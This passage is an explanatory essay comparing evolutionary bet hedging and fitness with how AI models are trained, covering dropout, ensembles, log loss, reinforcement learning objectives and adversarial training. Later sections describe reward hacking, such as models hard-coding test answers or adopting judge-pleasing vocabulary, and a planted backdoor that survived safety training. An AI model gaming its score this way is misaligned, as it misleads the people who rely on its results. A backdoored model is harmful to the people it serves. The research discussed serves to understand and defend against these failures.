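In training, *C* differs from one parameter to another and shrinks as the model fits its examples, so SGD has no single temperature. Sella and Hirsh's result describes where a population settles after a very long time, but a training run may stop well before it settles.

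Developers also control the temperature, or noise level, of training by choosing the learning rate and batch size, and they usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run. Cutting it to a tenth without changing the batch size is like making a population ten times as large. The model can then keep small improvements that the earlier noise would have disturbed. A species with a small population cannot choose to grow so that selection will preserve finer adaptations.

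Even at a constant temperature, training can accumulate a weak but consistent push. Over *T* steps, the push grows in proportion to *T*, while independent noise grows only in proportion to √*T*. If the average slope is a hundredth the size of typical minibatch noise, the accumulated push exceeds the accumulated noise after about 10,000 steps. More time does not get a species past the drift barrier in the same way, because new harmful mutations keep arriving. Training can still miss improvements, especially if the relevant examples are rare. But unneeded parts in a trained model would be weak evidence of anything like genetic drift.

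### Genes that work in many combinations

In a species that reproduces sexually, a gene has to work with a different set of partners in each generation. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008), in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, argue that selection therefore favors gene variants that perform well in many combinations. They call this property *mixability*. Suppose that a specialist variant and a generalist variant can each occur with either of two partner genes, P and Q, giving these fitnesses:

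| | With P | With Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Generalist | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Without recombination, the lineage that combines the specialist with P outgrows all the others, but recombination keeps breaking up that combination. If P and Q are equally common and offspring receive them at random, the generalist spreads because it does better on average. But P also does better than Q on average, so P becomes more common. Once P makes up more than 62.5 percent of the partners, the specialist does better on average, so recombination favors versatile genes only while their partners stay varied.

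The Simons Foundation's *Why sex* (2010) describes simulations in which sexual populations raised their average fitness less than asexual ones, but improved more in mixability, the ability of genes to work in many combinations. Giving up some immediate performance for mixability is close to hedging. Biologists still dispute why sex evolved, however, and recombination can also speed up adaptation by separating a helpful mutation from harmful ones in the same genome.

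Testing a gene variant in a few combinations can show how it will do in many others. Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, simulated one generation in a population of 2,000 with 16 genes and two variants of each, or 65,536 possible combinations. One variant of a gene was on average about 1.1 percent fitter than the other across all combinations. Selection tested only 4.3 percent of the combinations but favored the better variant in 58 percent of trials. In simulations without drift, selection favored the better variant in 98 to 100 percent of trials when the fitness difference was at least 8 percent. These results cover new combinations of existing variants, not combinations with future mutations.

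Vasylenko and colleagues add that mixability theory helped to motivate a key advance behind the success of deep learning in 2012. The description fits dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton's group introduced that year and compared with the role of sex in evolution. If dropout switches off half of a network's units at each step, a unit that depends on three particular other units has all three available in only one step out of eight. Training therefore favors units that are useful in combination with many others.

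Dropout can maintain this pressure more reliably than sex does. In the two-gene example, P can take over the population and make versatility unnecessary, whereas a developer using dropout keeps the partners changing throughout training. Developers can also omit dropout, as some have when pretraining large language models.

### One model, many copies

A natural population contains many designs at once. Even in a flask, two major groups of cells coexisted in one long-running *E. coli* population. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* suggests that each group may have supplied the other with a useful product. If a species lives on several islands with little migration between them, each island's population can settle on a different fitness peak. A disease that destroys one population may then leave the others alive.

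An ordinary training run produces one lineage of parameters. A developer may train several candidates, but often deploys one and runs a very large number of copies. The copies all have the same gaps in knowledge and hidden weaknesses, so a phrase that makes one copy ignore its instructions will probably work on the others.

Choosing among whole models can also produce what biologists call hitchhiking. When a helpful mutation spreads through bacteria that reproduce without recombination, any harmful mutations in the same genome spread with it. Gradient descent largely avoids this because it calculates a separate slope for every parameter. But a developer who picks one of five finished models for its programming ability also gets all of that model's other traits, including any that the tests did not cover.

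Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer to 1 percent of questions, and that three models answer each question and take a majority vote. How often the vote fails depends on how much the models' errors overlap:

- If the three always fail on the same questions, the vote fails on 1 percent of them.
- If their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about 0.03 percent.
- If half of each model's failures are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the vote fails on about 0.51 percent.

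In the third case, the vote removes almost all of the independent failures but none of the shared ones, so adding a hundred more models with the same weakness would not bring the failure rate below 0.5 percent.

Identical copies of a language model can give different answers because they usually generate text partly at random. Asking the same model several times can reveal occasional errors, but it is much less useful for detecting an error that the model repeats nearly every time. Giving the copies different instructions or sources of information may help more, though they all still use the same parameters.

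An *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models whose answers are combined, can restore some of the missing diversity. Models that start with different parameters or see the examples in a different order can make different errors. But if they all train on the same data, they are likely to learn the same mistakes from it, and their developer may have rewarded the same bad habit in all of them. Training them on different data, with different methods and rewards, should make their errors differ more, but it takes more computation, and the average member may be worse than the single best model. An ensemble of this kind can be a hedged design even if every model in it is narrow.

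Competing companies provide some diversity without planning it, since a fault in one company's model may not appear in another's. This diversity protects customers less if the companies train on much of the same text or on each other's outputs. The protection also depends on customers being able to switch when one model fails. The number of products on the market is therefore a poor measure of how well protected their users are, and testing how often the products fail on the same tasks would be more useful.

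## When does a varying environment favor hedging, and does training vary in that way?

Bet hedging needs a varying environment, but variation alone is not enough. The same two conditions, equally common, can favor either a hedged design or a narrow one, depending on whether relatives meet the same condition at the same time and whether their results multiply or add up. Training data vary enormously, but most training adds results, which can favor the narrow design.

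### The same weather, two different winners

Suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely and that no plant can tell which is coming. A specialist plant leaves 4 offspring in a wet year and an average of 0.2 in a dry one. A generalist leaves 1.5 in either kind of year.

If a whole lineage lives in one valley, all its members have the same weather. After one wet year and one dry year, a specialist lineage is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 times its original size, and a generalist lineage is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times. The specialist lineage has shrunk, while the generalist lineage has grown. Because growth multiplies across generations, the average growth factor per generation is the square root of each product, which is 0.89 for the specialist and 1.5 for the generalist. This average is called the *geometric mean fitness*.

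If the seeds scatter so widely that each plant has its own weather, about half of a large lineage gets a wet year in every generation. A thousand specialists then leave 500 × 4 + 500 × 0.2 = 2,100 offspring, so their lineage grows each generation by a factor of 2.1, the arithmetic mean of 4 and 0.2. The specialists therefore outgrow the generalists, whose lineage still grows by a factor of 1.5.

The arithmetic mean is misleading in the valley because it comes mostly from a few lucky histories. After ten generations, the expected size of a specialist lineage is 2.1¹⁰, or about 1,668 times its starting size, compared with 58 times for the generalist. But about 92 percent of the specialist's expected size comes from histories with at least nine wet years, which have a 1 percent chance of occurring. The specialist needs at least seven wet years out of ten to finish ahead, and it has a 17 percent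 chance of getting them. Over 100 generations, its chance of being ahead falls to about one in 5,000.

*The evolutionary advantage of heritable phenotypic heterogeneity* credits the geneticist John Gillespie with establishing the principle that a gene variant with higher average fitness can lose to one whose fitness varies less between generations. In small populations, the principle is only a guide. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* cites a case in which two strategies' geometric means differed by about 0.01, and the strategy more likely to take over changed at a population size of about 100. The two plants' geometric means differ by much more than that.

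### Sharing the risk and adding up the results

*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines bet hedging as a strategy that raises a genotype's geometric mean fitness while lowering its arithmetic mean. The generalist in the valley fits this definition. It is a *conservative* bet hedger because all its members are the same low-risk type. A *diversifying* bet hedger produces members of different types, so that no single condition hurts them all. If 28 percent of a lineage's seeds grew into specialists and the rest into generalists, the lineage would multiply by 2.2 in wet years and 1.14 in dry ones. Its geometric mean would be 1.58, higher than that of either pure type.

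A hedged design can also win without bet hedging. Suppose the specialist left only 2.5 offspring in a wet year. Its arithmetic mean would be 1.35, lower than the generalist's, so the generalist would win even if each plant experienced wet or dry conditions independently of the others. The generalist would still give up some wet-year success to do acceptably in both conditions. Averaging therefore rules out only those hedged designs that lower average success to make it steadier.

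Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated populations of 5,000 individuals that chose between a safe payoff of 1.8 and a risky one of 0.2 or 3.8. They varied how closely the individuals' luck was linked and how many payoffs each individual added up before reproducing. When individuals reproduced after a single payoff, the populations evolved to choose the safe option if everyone shared the same luck. They evolved to choose the risky option if luck was independent or only weakly linked, even though half the risk-takers had hardly any offspring. With ten payoffs per lifetime, individuals chose the risky option nearly every time, however closely their luck was linked.

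Adding up payoffs has the same effect on the plants. Suppose the whole lineage shares each year's weather, but every plant lives for several years and reproduces once, in proportion to its average yearly yield. With two years per lifetime, the specialist's geometric mean is 1.37, so the generalist still wins. With three years it is 1.64, and the specialist wins. Good and bad years partly cancel out within each lifetime, so average yields vary less between generations.

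Bet hedging also depends on the plant being unable to predict the weather. A plant that could detect the coming weather and grow in the better form would leave 4 offspring in wet years and 1.5 in dry ones. Its geometric mean would be 2.45, higher than that of either the generalist or the mixture.

### A small pressure toward generalists

Independent draws do not cancel perfectly in a finite population. By chance, eight of ten specialists might have a dry year. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, studied whether this chance variation can favor generalists. Each generation of their model has four steps:

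1. Every individual draws its own surroundings at random from a fixed set.
2. The individuals compete to fill the *N* places in the next generation, with chances proportional to their fitness in the surroundings they drew.
3. The offspring start afresh, without inheriting their parents' surroundings.
4. Some offspring mutate.

Let *f* be a genotype's average fitness across the possible surroundings and *V* its variance. When selection is strong and mutation is weak, the model behaves approximately like one without varied surroundings but with a smaller effective population:

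effective population size ≈ *N* / (1 + *V*/*f*²)

For the specialist plant, *f* is 2.1 and *V* is 3.61, so *V*/*f*² is about 0.82 and the effective size is 55 percent of *N*. The generalist has no variance, so its effective size is *N*. A population dominated by specialists would therefore drift more. The formula assumes small differences in average fitness, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

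Their equations also imply that variance reduces a genotype's effective average fitness by about *V* divided by the product of *N* and the population's average fitness. With 128 plants, the specialist would lose about 0.013 of its 2.1, too little to cancel its lead of 0.6. With a million plants, the loss would be almost zero.

Ferretti and colleagues therefore expected a negligible effect even in populations of about 100, but simulations with 128 individuals showed a large one. The simulated genotypes had similar average fitness, and the one with the highest average also had the highest variance. Populations contained many more generalists when each member drew its own surroundings than when all members evolved under the average of those surroundings. Random fluctuations were strongest when the most variable genotype, which was also the fittest on average, dominated, so they kept moving the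 population out of that state. The population stayed longer in states with less variance, where the fluctuations were weaker.

This bias fades in large populations because selection on average fitness grows stronger relative to chance. It also requires a tradeoff between high average performance and steady performance. Ferretti and colleagues built that tradeoff into their simulation and point out that without it, the fittest genotypes would already be the best generalists.

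### Log loss and points for correct guesses

Pretraining scores a language model by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so a model that minimizes total log loss maximizes the product of those probabilities. Yearly growth multiplies in the same way in the valley, where one lineage lives through every year.

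Suppose that in some context the next word is "tea" 60 percent of the time and "coffee" 40 percent, and nothing in the context indicates which it will be. The table compares two ways of scoring a model. The first is the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the actual next word, which log loss rewards. The second is how often it guesses correctly when it samples words from its stated probabilities.

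| Probability given to "tea" | Geometric mean probability of the actual word | Share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 52% |
| 90% | 0.37 | 58% |
| 100% | 0 | 60% |

Log loss is lowest when the model reports 60 and 40 percent. In general, log loss favors *calibrated* probabilities, which match how often things happen. A reward of one point per correct guess instead favors always choosing "tea."

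In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs found the same pattern in gambling. Suppose a gambler must divide all her money between the two words, and a bookmaker doubles whatever she stakes on the right one. Betting everything on "tea" gives the highest average return, a factor of 1.2 per bet, but she loses all her money the first time the word is "coffee." Staking 60 percent on "tea" and 40 percent on "coffee" gives the fastest long-run growth, about 2 percent per bet. A thousand gamblers who pooled their winnings after independent bets would do better to put everything on "tea." *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* similarly compares dormant seeds to a diversified investment portfolio.

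Pretraining therefore favors a kind of hedging, but only where the context leaves the model uncertain, and only at the frequencies in its training data. If "coffee" became the usual word after training, a model that still gave it a probability of 40 percent would be wrong. Log loss also gives little weight to rare conditions. Suppose one language makes up a thousandth of the text, and a model gives each token in that language a probability of one in a million. This adds 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.014, to the average loss. Raising the probability of every other token by 1.4 percent would offset this.

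Reinforcement learning usually maximizes expected reward, the arithmetic mean over many attempts. If the model gets a point for each correct answer, it earns the most by putting all its probability on the best guess, which is one reason trained models' outputs lose variety. A penalty for departing from the original model preserves some of that variety. In a common version, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a β of 0.1, the model in the example would go from choosing "tea" 60 percent of the time to choosing it about 92 percent of the time.

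### Objectives between the average and the product

The details of a reinforcement learning method can change which average it maximizes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyzed training on questions whose answers are either right or wrong. They showed that several popular methods maximize the average, over all questions, of some increasing function of *p*, the model's chance of answering a question correctly.

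REINFORCE, a basic method that makes rewarded answers more likely, maximizes the average success rate, *p*. *Rejection sampling* draws several answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the model on the rest. It comes close to maximizing the average of ln *p*, and so the geometric mean of the success rates. GRPO comes close to maximizing the average of arcsin(√*p*).

The slope of each function measures how much a small improvement in *p* counts under that method. Only the ratios within a column matter.

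| Current chance of a correct answer | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.05 | 4.6 |

Rejection sampling puts by far the most weight on questions the model usually gets wrong, which favors even performance. GRPO puts extra weight both on those questions and on ones the model usually gets right. Suppose half the questions are algebra and half are geometry. One model answers 95 percent of the algebra and 5 percent of the geometry correctly, and another answers 45 percent of each. The uneven model scores higher under REINFORCE because its average is 50 percent, against 45 for the even model. The even model scores higher under rejection sampling because its geometric mean is 45 percent, against 22 for the uneven one. Under GRPO, the uneven model scores slightly higher.

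This is the closest match to the valley among ordinary methods of training language models. But rejection sampling skips a question if none of the answers it draws is correct, which limits the weight it can give to very hard questions. With eight answers per question, that weight can never exceed 8. None of the three objectives depends on how a model divides its probability among different correct answers, so none directly rewards variety. A model flexible enough to answer everything correctly gets the best possible score on all three. The differences between them matter when a model has to give up some success on one kind of question to gain it on another, or when training stops early. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the alternatives to the plain average.

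### Goals that change over time

Changing goals can also favor designs that are easy to convert from one goal to another. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved simulated networks under goals that varied in a modular way, meaning that successive goals combined the same sub-problems differently. For example, a circuit might first have to detect that X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W, and the next goal might replace "and" with "or." A circuit with one part for each comparison and a third part that combines the results needs only a small change when the goal switches.

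Over many switches, the populations moved to a region where the fitness peaks for the different goals were close together, and the networks in that region tended to be modular. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, found the same effect in a model simple enough to solve with algebra. Their model may also explain why evolution can be much faster when goals vary in this way than when the goal is constant.

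At any moment, each of these circuits suits the current goal and fails at the other. They have become easy to modify, which helps a lineage that keeps evolving but does little for a model whose parameters stay fixed after release. It is also unclear how well the result applies to neural networks, because informal attempts to reproduce that part of the work have not clearly succeeded.

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) studied how the speed of switching affects what evolves. They simulated a gene network that controlled the development of insect-like bodies. Four features, such as antennae and forewings, could each be present or absent. The full set of targets contained eight combinations of these features, but the population evolved with only three of them as targets, one at a time. The researchers then started the network from random gene activity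 to see which bodies it tended to produce.

- With a switch every 2 generations, it always produced one compromise, made of the features that were most common among the three targets. This body matched none of the targets but did best on average.
- With a switch every 4 million generations, it produced only the first target.
- With a switch every 40,000 generations, it produced all three targets and, less often, three new combinations of their features.

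The compromise is a hedged design in the sense used here. The third network could instead produce several specialized bodies, but it produced its past targets too often and never produced the whole set of eight. At a similar switching rate, it overfitted, as its fit to past targets kept improving while its fit to the full set got worse.

Random noise in the targets only delayed the overfitting. A penalty on the strength of the connections between genes kept it from getting worse, and a penalty that favored fewer connections removed it, so that the network produced all eight bodies. If this last penalty was too strong, the network learned nothing. Sparse connections probably worked partly because the four features in this task varied independently, so a good solution needed few links between them. Without one of these penalties, no rate of environmental switching that Kouvaris and colleagues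 tried was enough to prepare the population for new conditions.

### Which kinds of training resemble the valley?

We can treat the specialist and the generalist as two AI models, and their numbers of offspring as the rewards they earn in two equally common conditions. Which model ranks higher then depends on the training method.

| What training favors | Specialist | Generalist | Preferred model |
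|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward (shuffled data, domain randomization) | 2.1 | 1.5 | Specialist |
| Highest geometric mean (a logarithmic objective) | 0.89 | 1.5 | Generalist |
| Highest reward in the worst condition (worst-group training) | 0.2 | 1.5 | Generalist |
| Highest reward in the latest condition, if wet (tasks in sequence) | 4 | 1.5 | Specialist |
| Highest reward in the latest condition, if dry (tasks in sequence) | 0.2 | 1.5 | Generalist |

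Developers usually shuffle their training examples, so each minibatch contains many kinds. This resembles very fast switching between environments, which could favor a compromise among them. A large model can usually avoid compromising because it can identify the kind of example from the input, like the plant that detects the weather. For example, it can answer French questions in French and English ones in English. Training still favors a compromise where the model cannot distinguish the conditions or lacks the capacity to learn them all.

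Shuffling can also hide which patterns hold in every source of data. Ferretti and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that weights four signals. The average strengths of the signals are (2, 5, 0, 0) in one source, (2, 0, 5, 0) in a second, and (2, 0, 0, 5) in a third, which the classifier never sees in training. Only the first signal is reliable. If the total size of the weights is fixed, the best classifier for the first two sources combined relies mostly on the second and third signals. It scores about 4.1 on both training sources but only 1.0 on the new one. A classifier that used only the first signal would score 2 on all three.

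They suggest that drawing each minibatch from a single source would help, because the updates would fluctuate more for unreliable signals. Their simulations tested the evolutionary version of this idea, not the training of neural networks. If a developer uses large minibatches that each mix all the sources, the fluctuations mostly disappear, just as the pressure toward generalists mostly disappears in a large population.

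When a model trains on one task for a long time and then on another, the examples in each update share a condition, as the organisms in the valley do. But SGD adds its updates, whereas a lineage's growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A lineage that a drought reduces to zero can therefore never recover, while a model that fails on a minibatch gets a large correction. Training on tasks in sequence usually produces a model suited to the latest one. Leong and colleagues note that older models often quickly forgot earlier tasks when they learned new ones, although newer methods have made progress against this. Mixing old examples into the new training also reduces forgetting, but it does so by restoring the average over tasks.

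Researchers who train robots in simulation often use domain randomization, which means varying the friction, weights and lighting at random so that the robot will cope with the real world. Each simulated attempt draws its own conditions, and the training procedure averages the rewards, as with the scattered seeds. This can still produce a broadly capable controller, because success in many conditions often raises the average. But if a risky controller does extremely well on smooth floors and falls over on rough ones, the average may favor it. A controller that can sense the friction and adjust its steps can avoid this tradeoff.

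In worst-group training, the developer divides the examples into groups and trains the model to do as well as possible on its worst group. This favors the generalist more strongly than the valley does. It would even favor a third model that earned 0.3 in both conditions over the specialist, because the specialist earns less than 0.3 in its worse condition, although its geometric mean is almost three times as high as the third model's.

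Worst-group training protects only the groups that the developer has defined. In the four-signal example, the classifier with the best average on the two training sources also has the best worst case, because it scores the same on both. Worst-group training would therefore choose it too and do just as badly on the third source. The method also makes little difference if a model can fit every training example perfectly, since its error is then zero in every group. For the method to help, a limit on the model, such as a penalty on its weights, has to keep it from memorizing the examples.

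In *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) propose changing how training combines gradients from different environments. They compare ordinary training to learning chess from two second-hand puzzle books, one with red arrows that give away the moves and the other with handwritten solutions. A learner could solve the puzzles in both books by reading the marks, but would then fail with a clean copy. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which keeps both shortcuts because each one helps in one book.

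The geometric mean of the gradients from two environments keeps only the changes that help in both. In the four-signal example, the gradients of the score are (2, 5, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5, 0). Their average is (2, 2.5, 2.5, 0), but their geometric mean, taken signal by signal, is (2, 0, 0, 0), which leaves only the reliable signal. The geometric mean is undefined when gradients have opposite signs, so Parascandolo and colleagues use the ordinary average but skip any parameter for which too few environments agree on the direction. They report better performance on unseen levels of a video game. However, the method slows learning and requires the developer to know which examples come from which environment.

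None of these methods preserves several designs in case conditions change. Mehta, Piliouras and colleagues (2015) give a mathematical reason why this can matter in *Mutation, Sexual Reproduction and Survival in Dynamic Environments*. In their model, the whole population shares one randomly changing environment, and each type of organism would die out in at least one of the possible environments. Without mutation, the population eventually narrows to a single type and dies out when an environment fatal to that type arrives, whereas with mutation it has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

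Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, directly imitates diversifying bet hedging in AI by keeping a swarm of models with randomly changed parameters. When the environment shifts, the method gives more weight to the models that have recently been most accurate. The random changes make the typical model worse and bring no benefit if the environment stays the same. In the tests, the mutated swarm supplied the best model after about 80 percent of the shifts. So far, the evidence comes from artificial problems in linear regression, a much simpler task than training a language model. A swarm of large models would also need far more computation.

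Developers can also create something like the valley through the way they choose models for release. Suppose a model must pass all of ten independent tests to be released. A model with a 99 percent chance of passing each of nine tests and a 10 percent chance of passing the tenth averages about 90 percent, but has only a 9 percent chance of passing them all. A model with an 85 percent chance on every test has a 20 percent chance of passing them all. Because the chances multiply, this rule favors the model that performs more evenly, but only across the conditions the developer thought to test.

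## Is a training objective more fixed than fitness, and easier to exploit?

Rivals, prey and parasites adapt to each other, so the traits that natural selection favors can keep changing even in a constant climate. A training objective usually changes less, though developers can revise it between stages or train a model against opponents that improve. It is also easier to exploit than fitness, because a model can raise its score without doing what its designers wanted, whereas no organism can leave descendants without reproducing.

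### What fitness measures

Nature has no equivalent of a loss function, the formula a training program uses to calculate a model's error. Fitness is relative, so a bacterium that divides every 30 minutes is fit among rivals that take 40 minutes but not among rivals that take 20.

Fitness can also depend on how common each type is. In a species with two sexes, every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. If 20 males and 80 females have 160 children, the average male has 8 and the average female has 2. On average, a son then gives his parents four times as many grandchildren as a daughter does, so selection favors genes that lead parents to have more sons. The advantage shrinks as males become more common and disappears when the sexes are equally common, provided that sons and daughters take the same effort to raise.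 This even split doesn't protect a lineage against uncertainty, so a stable mixture of types is not enough to show that selection favored hedging.

Selection can even make a whole population less productive. Suppose some bushes evolve trunks, which lift their leaves above their neighbors'. The neighbors weaken in the shade, and the new trees spread. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade each other and grow wood with energy that used to go into fruit. Fitter plants left more offspring at every stage, but the average plant now produces fewer seeds. With a fixed loss function, a small enough step of gradient descent on all the data can't make the average error worse in this way.

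When rivals evolve too, the same trait can be an advantage at one time and a burden at another. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote. They kill their unprotected neighbors, but once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy. Strains that make only the antidote then outgrow the toxin-makers, and strains that make neither eventually outgrow the antidote-makers. This leaves the population vulnerable again, so toxin-makers can return. At each stage, selection favors the strain that suits its current neighbors, which is closer to narrow optimization than to hedging.

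### Does a moving target spoil the comparison?

Some critics of the analogy between evolution and AI training argue that fitness only measures how strongly natural selection favors a trait, and is not what selection selects for. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets three quarters of the pale ones breed and one quarter of the dark ones. The pale moths have three times the fitness of the dark ones, but the breeder is selecting for pale wings, and it would be odd to say she is selecting for fitness. The fitness ratio measures how strongly she favors pale moths, and it would reverse if she came to favor dark ones instead.

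Natural selection on England's peppered moths reversed in the same way. Dark moths spread when soot blackened the cities, because birds found them harder to see, and pale moths returned when the air became cleaner. On the critics' view, evolution selected for different traits at different times and never for the number of descendants itself, so it is unsurprising that people don't organize their lives around having as many children as possible. A developer who trains an image classifier, by contrast, rewards correct labels throughout training. The critics conclude that a trained model should stay closer to its objective than humans have to reproduction.

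The usual reply is that targets often change in AI too, especially in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several systems learn while playing with or against each other. A program learning the board game Go may win early games with a crude tactic because its opponents are weak. Once the opponents learn to answer it, the tactic stops earning rewards, although the rule for winning has not changed. Survival likewise explains both of the moths' color changes. The breeder determined which moths were fit by choosing a color, while in the sooty cities the color that spread depended on which moths survived. We could also describe the favored trait as "match the background," which stayed the same throughout. Some hares have evolved a conditional rule of this kind and grow a white coat only in winter.

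The value of a tactic can change in both Go and bacterial evolution. An opening move in Go can go from winning to losing as opponents improve, and selection favors bacteria that make a toxin at one time and bacteria that don't at another. A critic can answer that Go always rewards winning, but this compares the goal in Go with a tactic in bacteria.

The reply seems right about the comparison. Whether we call the objective fixed depends on how abstractly we describe it, and the description doesn't affect which designs succeed. The value of hedging depends on how often the best design changes, and the best design can change often even if the rule stays the same. The critics' optimism about AI goals is a separate matter, since a model rewarded for one thing may learn to pursue something else that usually goes with it.

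### How much training objectives move

The loss function usually stays the same throughout a training run, but pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows have different objectives. Developers also replace data, add penalties and correct faulty rewards. These changes are rare compared with the number of updates to the model, so the model usually has time to adapt closely to one objective before it changes.

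In *self-play*, a model competes against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. If it faces only its latest copy, it can cycle like the toxin-making bacteria, learning to beat a new strategy while forgetting how to beat an old one. Developers can reduce this by keeping earlier copies as opponents, which favors strategies that work against many others. But opponents from the same training run may share the model's blind spots. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) points out that even superhuman systems trained by reinforcement learning remain vulnerable to simple attacks.

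*Adversarial training* uses an opponent whose only task is to find inputs that the model gets wrong. Howe and colleagues applied it to language models that classified text, for example as spam or not spam. Their main attack added ten tokens to the end of a message, using gradients to choose tokens that would change the model's answer. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting messages to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the ordinary data. The next round's attack therefore targeted the improved model.

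On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent after five rounds. Accuracy on ordinary messages usually stayed the same or improved. But no model, whatever its size, reliably resisted the attack when the added tokens came at the beginning of the message. Larger models resisted it fairly well when the tokens came nine tenths of the way through, so some protection carried over to similar attacks.

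Attacks also succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computation. This held at every model size in the study, but the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Canale (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and found that the computation needed to get the attack's success rate below 10 percent rose as the 0.60 power of model size. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for this defense, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 6 times. Pretraining computation rises faster, so the defense takes a smaller share of the total in larger models.

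Canale also planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behavior, in models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. If the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor, but otherwise it survived general safety training at four of the five sizes. As with the tokens at the beginning of a message, the defense worked best against threats that the training had included.

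For images, we can write the objective of adversarial training as:

minimize the average over examples of max *L*(θ, *x* + δ), with every part of δ no larger than ε

Here *x* is an image, δ is the attacker's change to it, and ε is the largest change that the developer allows. Training minimizes the model's error on the worst allowed version of each image, so it resembles worst-group training with a separate group for each example. An ε of 8/255 lets the attacker change each color value by up to about 3 percent of its range.

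*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 adversarially trained image classifiers, the newest from 2024. The first two columns of figures describe the most robust model on each task. The last column shows how much ordinary accuracy adversarially trained models lose on average, compared with normally trained models of identical architecture.

| Task | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
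|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 categories) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 categories) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (larger images, 1,000 categories; ε of 4/255) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

These image classifiers are hedged designs, because they give up accuracy on ordinary images to do better on attacked ones. Most of Howe and colleagues' text classifiers were simply better, since they gave up nothing measurable. The image models are also protected only against the kind of change the developer allowed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that state-of-the-art models have proved vulnerable to merely shifting or rotating an image.

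The computation needed for adversarial training can be a serious obstacle. If the attacker improves each image in ten steps, with one backward pass per step, training takes eleven passes instead of the usual one. *Generalist++* (2025) cut the attack from ten steps to three for its ImageNet experiments. A host species also uses resources to defend itself against parasites, but it can't set a limit on their attacks the way a developer chooses ε.

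### High scores without the intended result

A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest cheats the other bird, but it still reproduces. Natural selection has no separate score that the cuckoo could raise without reproducing. AI training does have such a score, produced by a reward model or a test program, for example. Developers use it as a *proxy objective*, a measurable substitute for what they want. Suppose they want a program that can sort any list, but their test uses only three lists. A program that just stores the three correct answers gets full marks but fails on a fourth list.

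*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites language models that hard-coded answers to pass tests and a racing-game agent that circled to collect points without finishing the race. Selective breeding can have the same weakness. A breeder who judged hens by the number of eggs in their nests would favor any hen that took eggs from her neighbors.

Reward hacking often produces narrowly optimized behavior. Stored answers, for example, do perfectly on one test and are useless elsewhere. A simple example shows why strong optimization favors such exploits. Suppose the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer measures quality correctly, except that one answer in 10,000 contains an exploit that scores 10 but has a quality of 0. A developer generates some number of answers and keeps the one with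 the highest score.

| Number of answers | Chance of choosing the exploit | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

At first, a larger search mainly finds better answers. But very good answers are rare, so further searching improves quality less and less, while the exploit gets its full score as soon as the search finds it. The score keeps rising after quality has started to fall. A scorer can therefore score 9,999 out of 10,000 answers correctly and still be a poor target for strong optimization.

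In 2023, Gao and colleagues found this pattern when they optimized language models against learned reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the proxy and the true reward grew with the strength of optimization, predictably enough to fit a formula.

The same thing can happen without any change to a model's parameters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in commercial use whose written instructions an automatic procedure kept revising. The system had to identify defects and explain its reasons, and a second model judged the explanations. One revision raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary that the judge rated highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is a single case from the author's own work, but it is clear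 because the developers had a second measure that did not depend on the judge.

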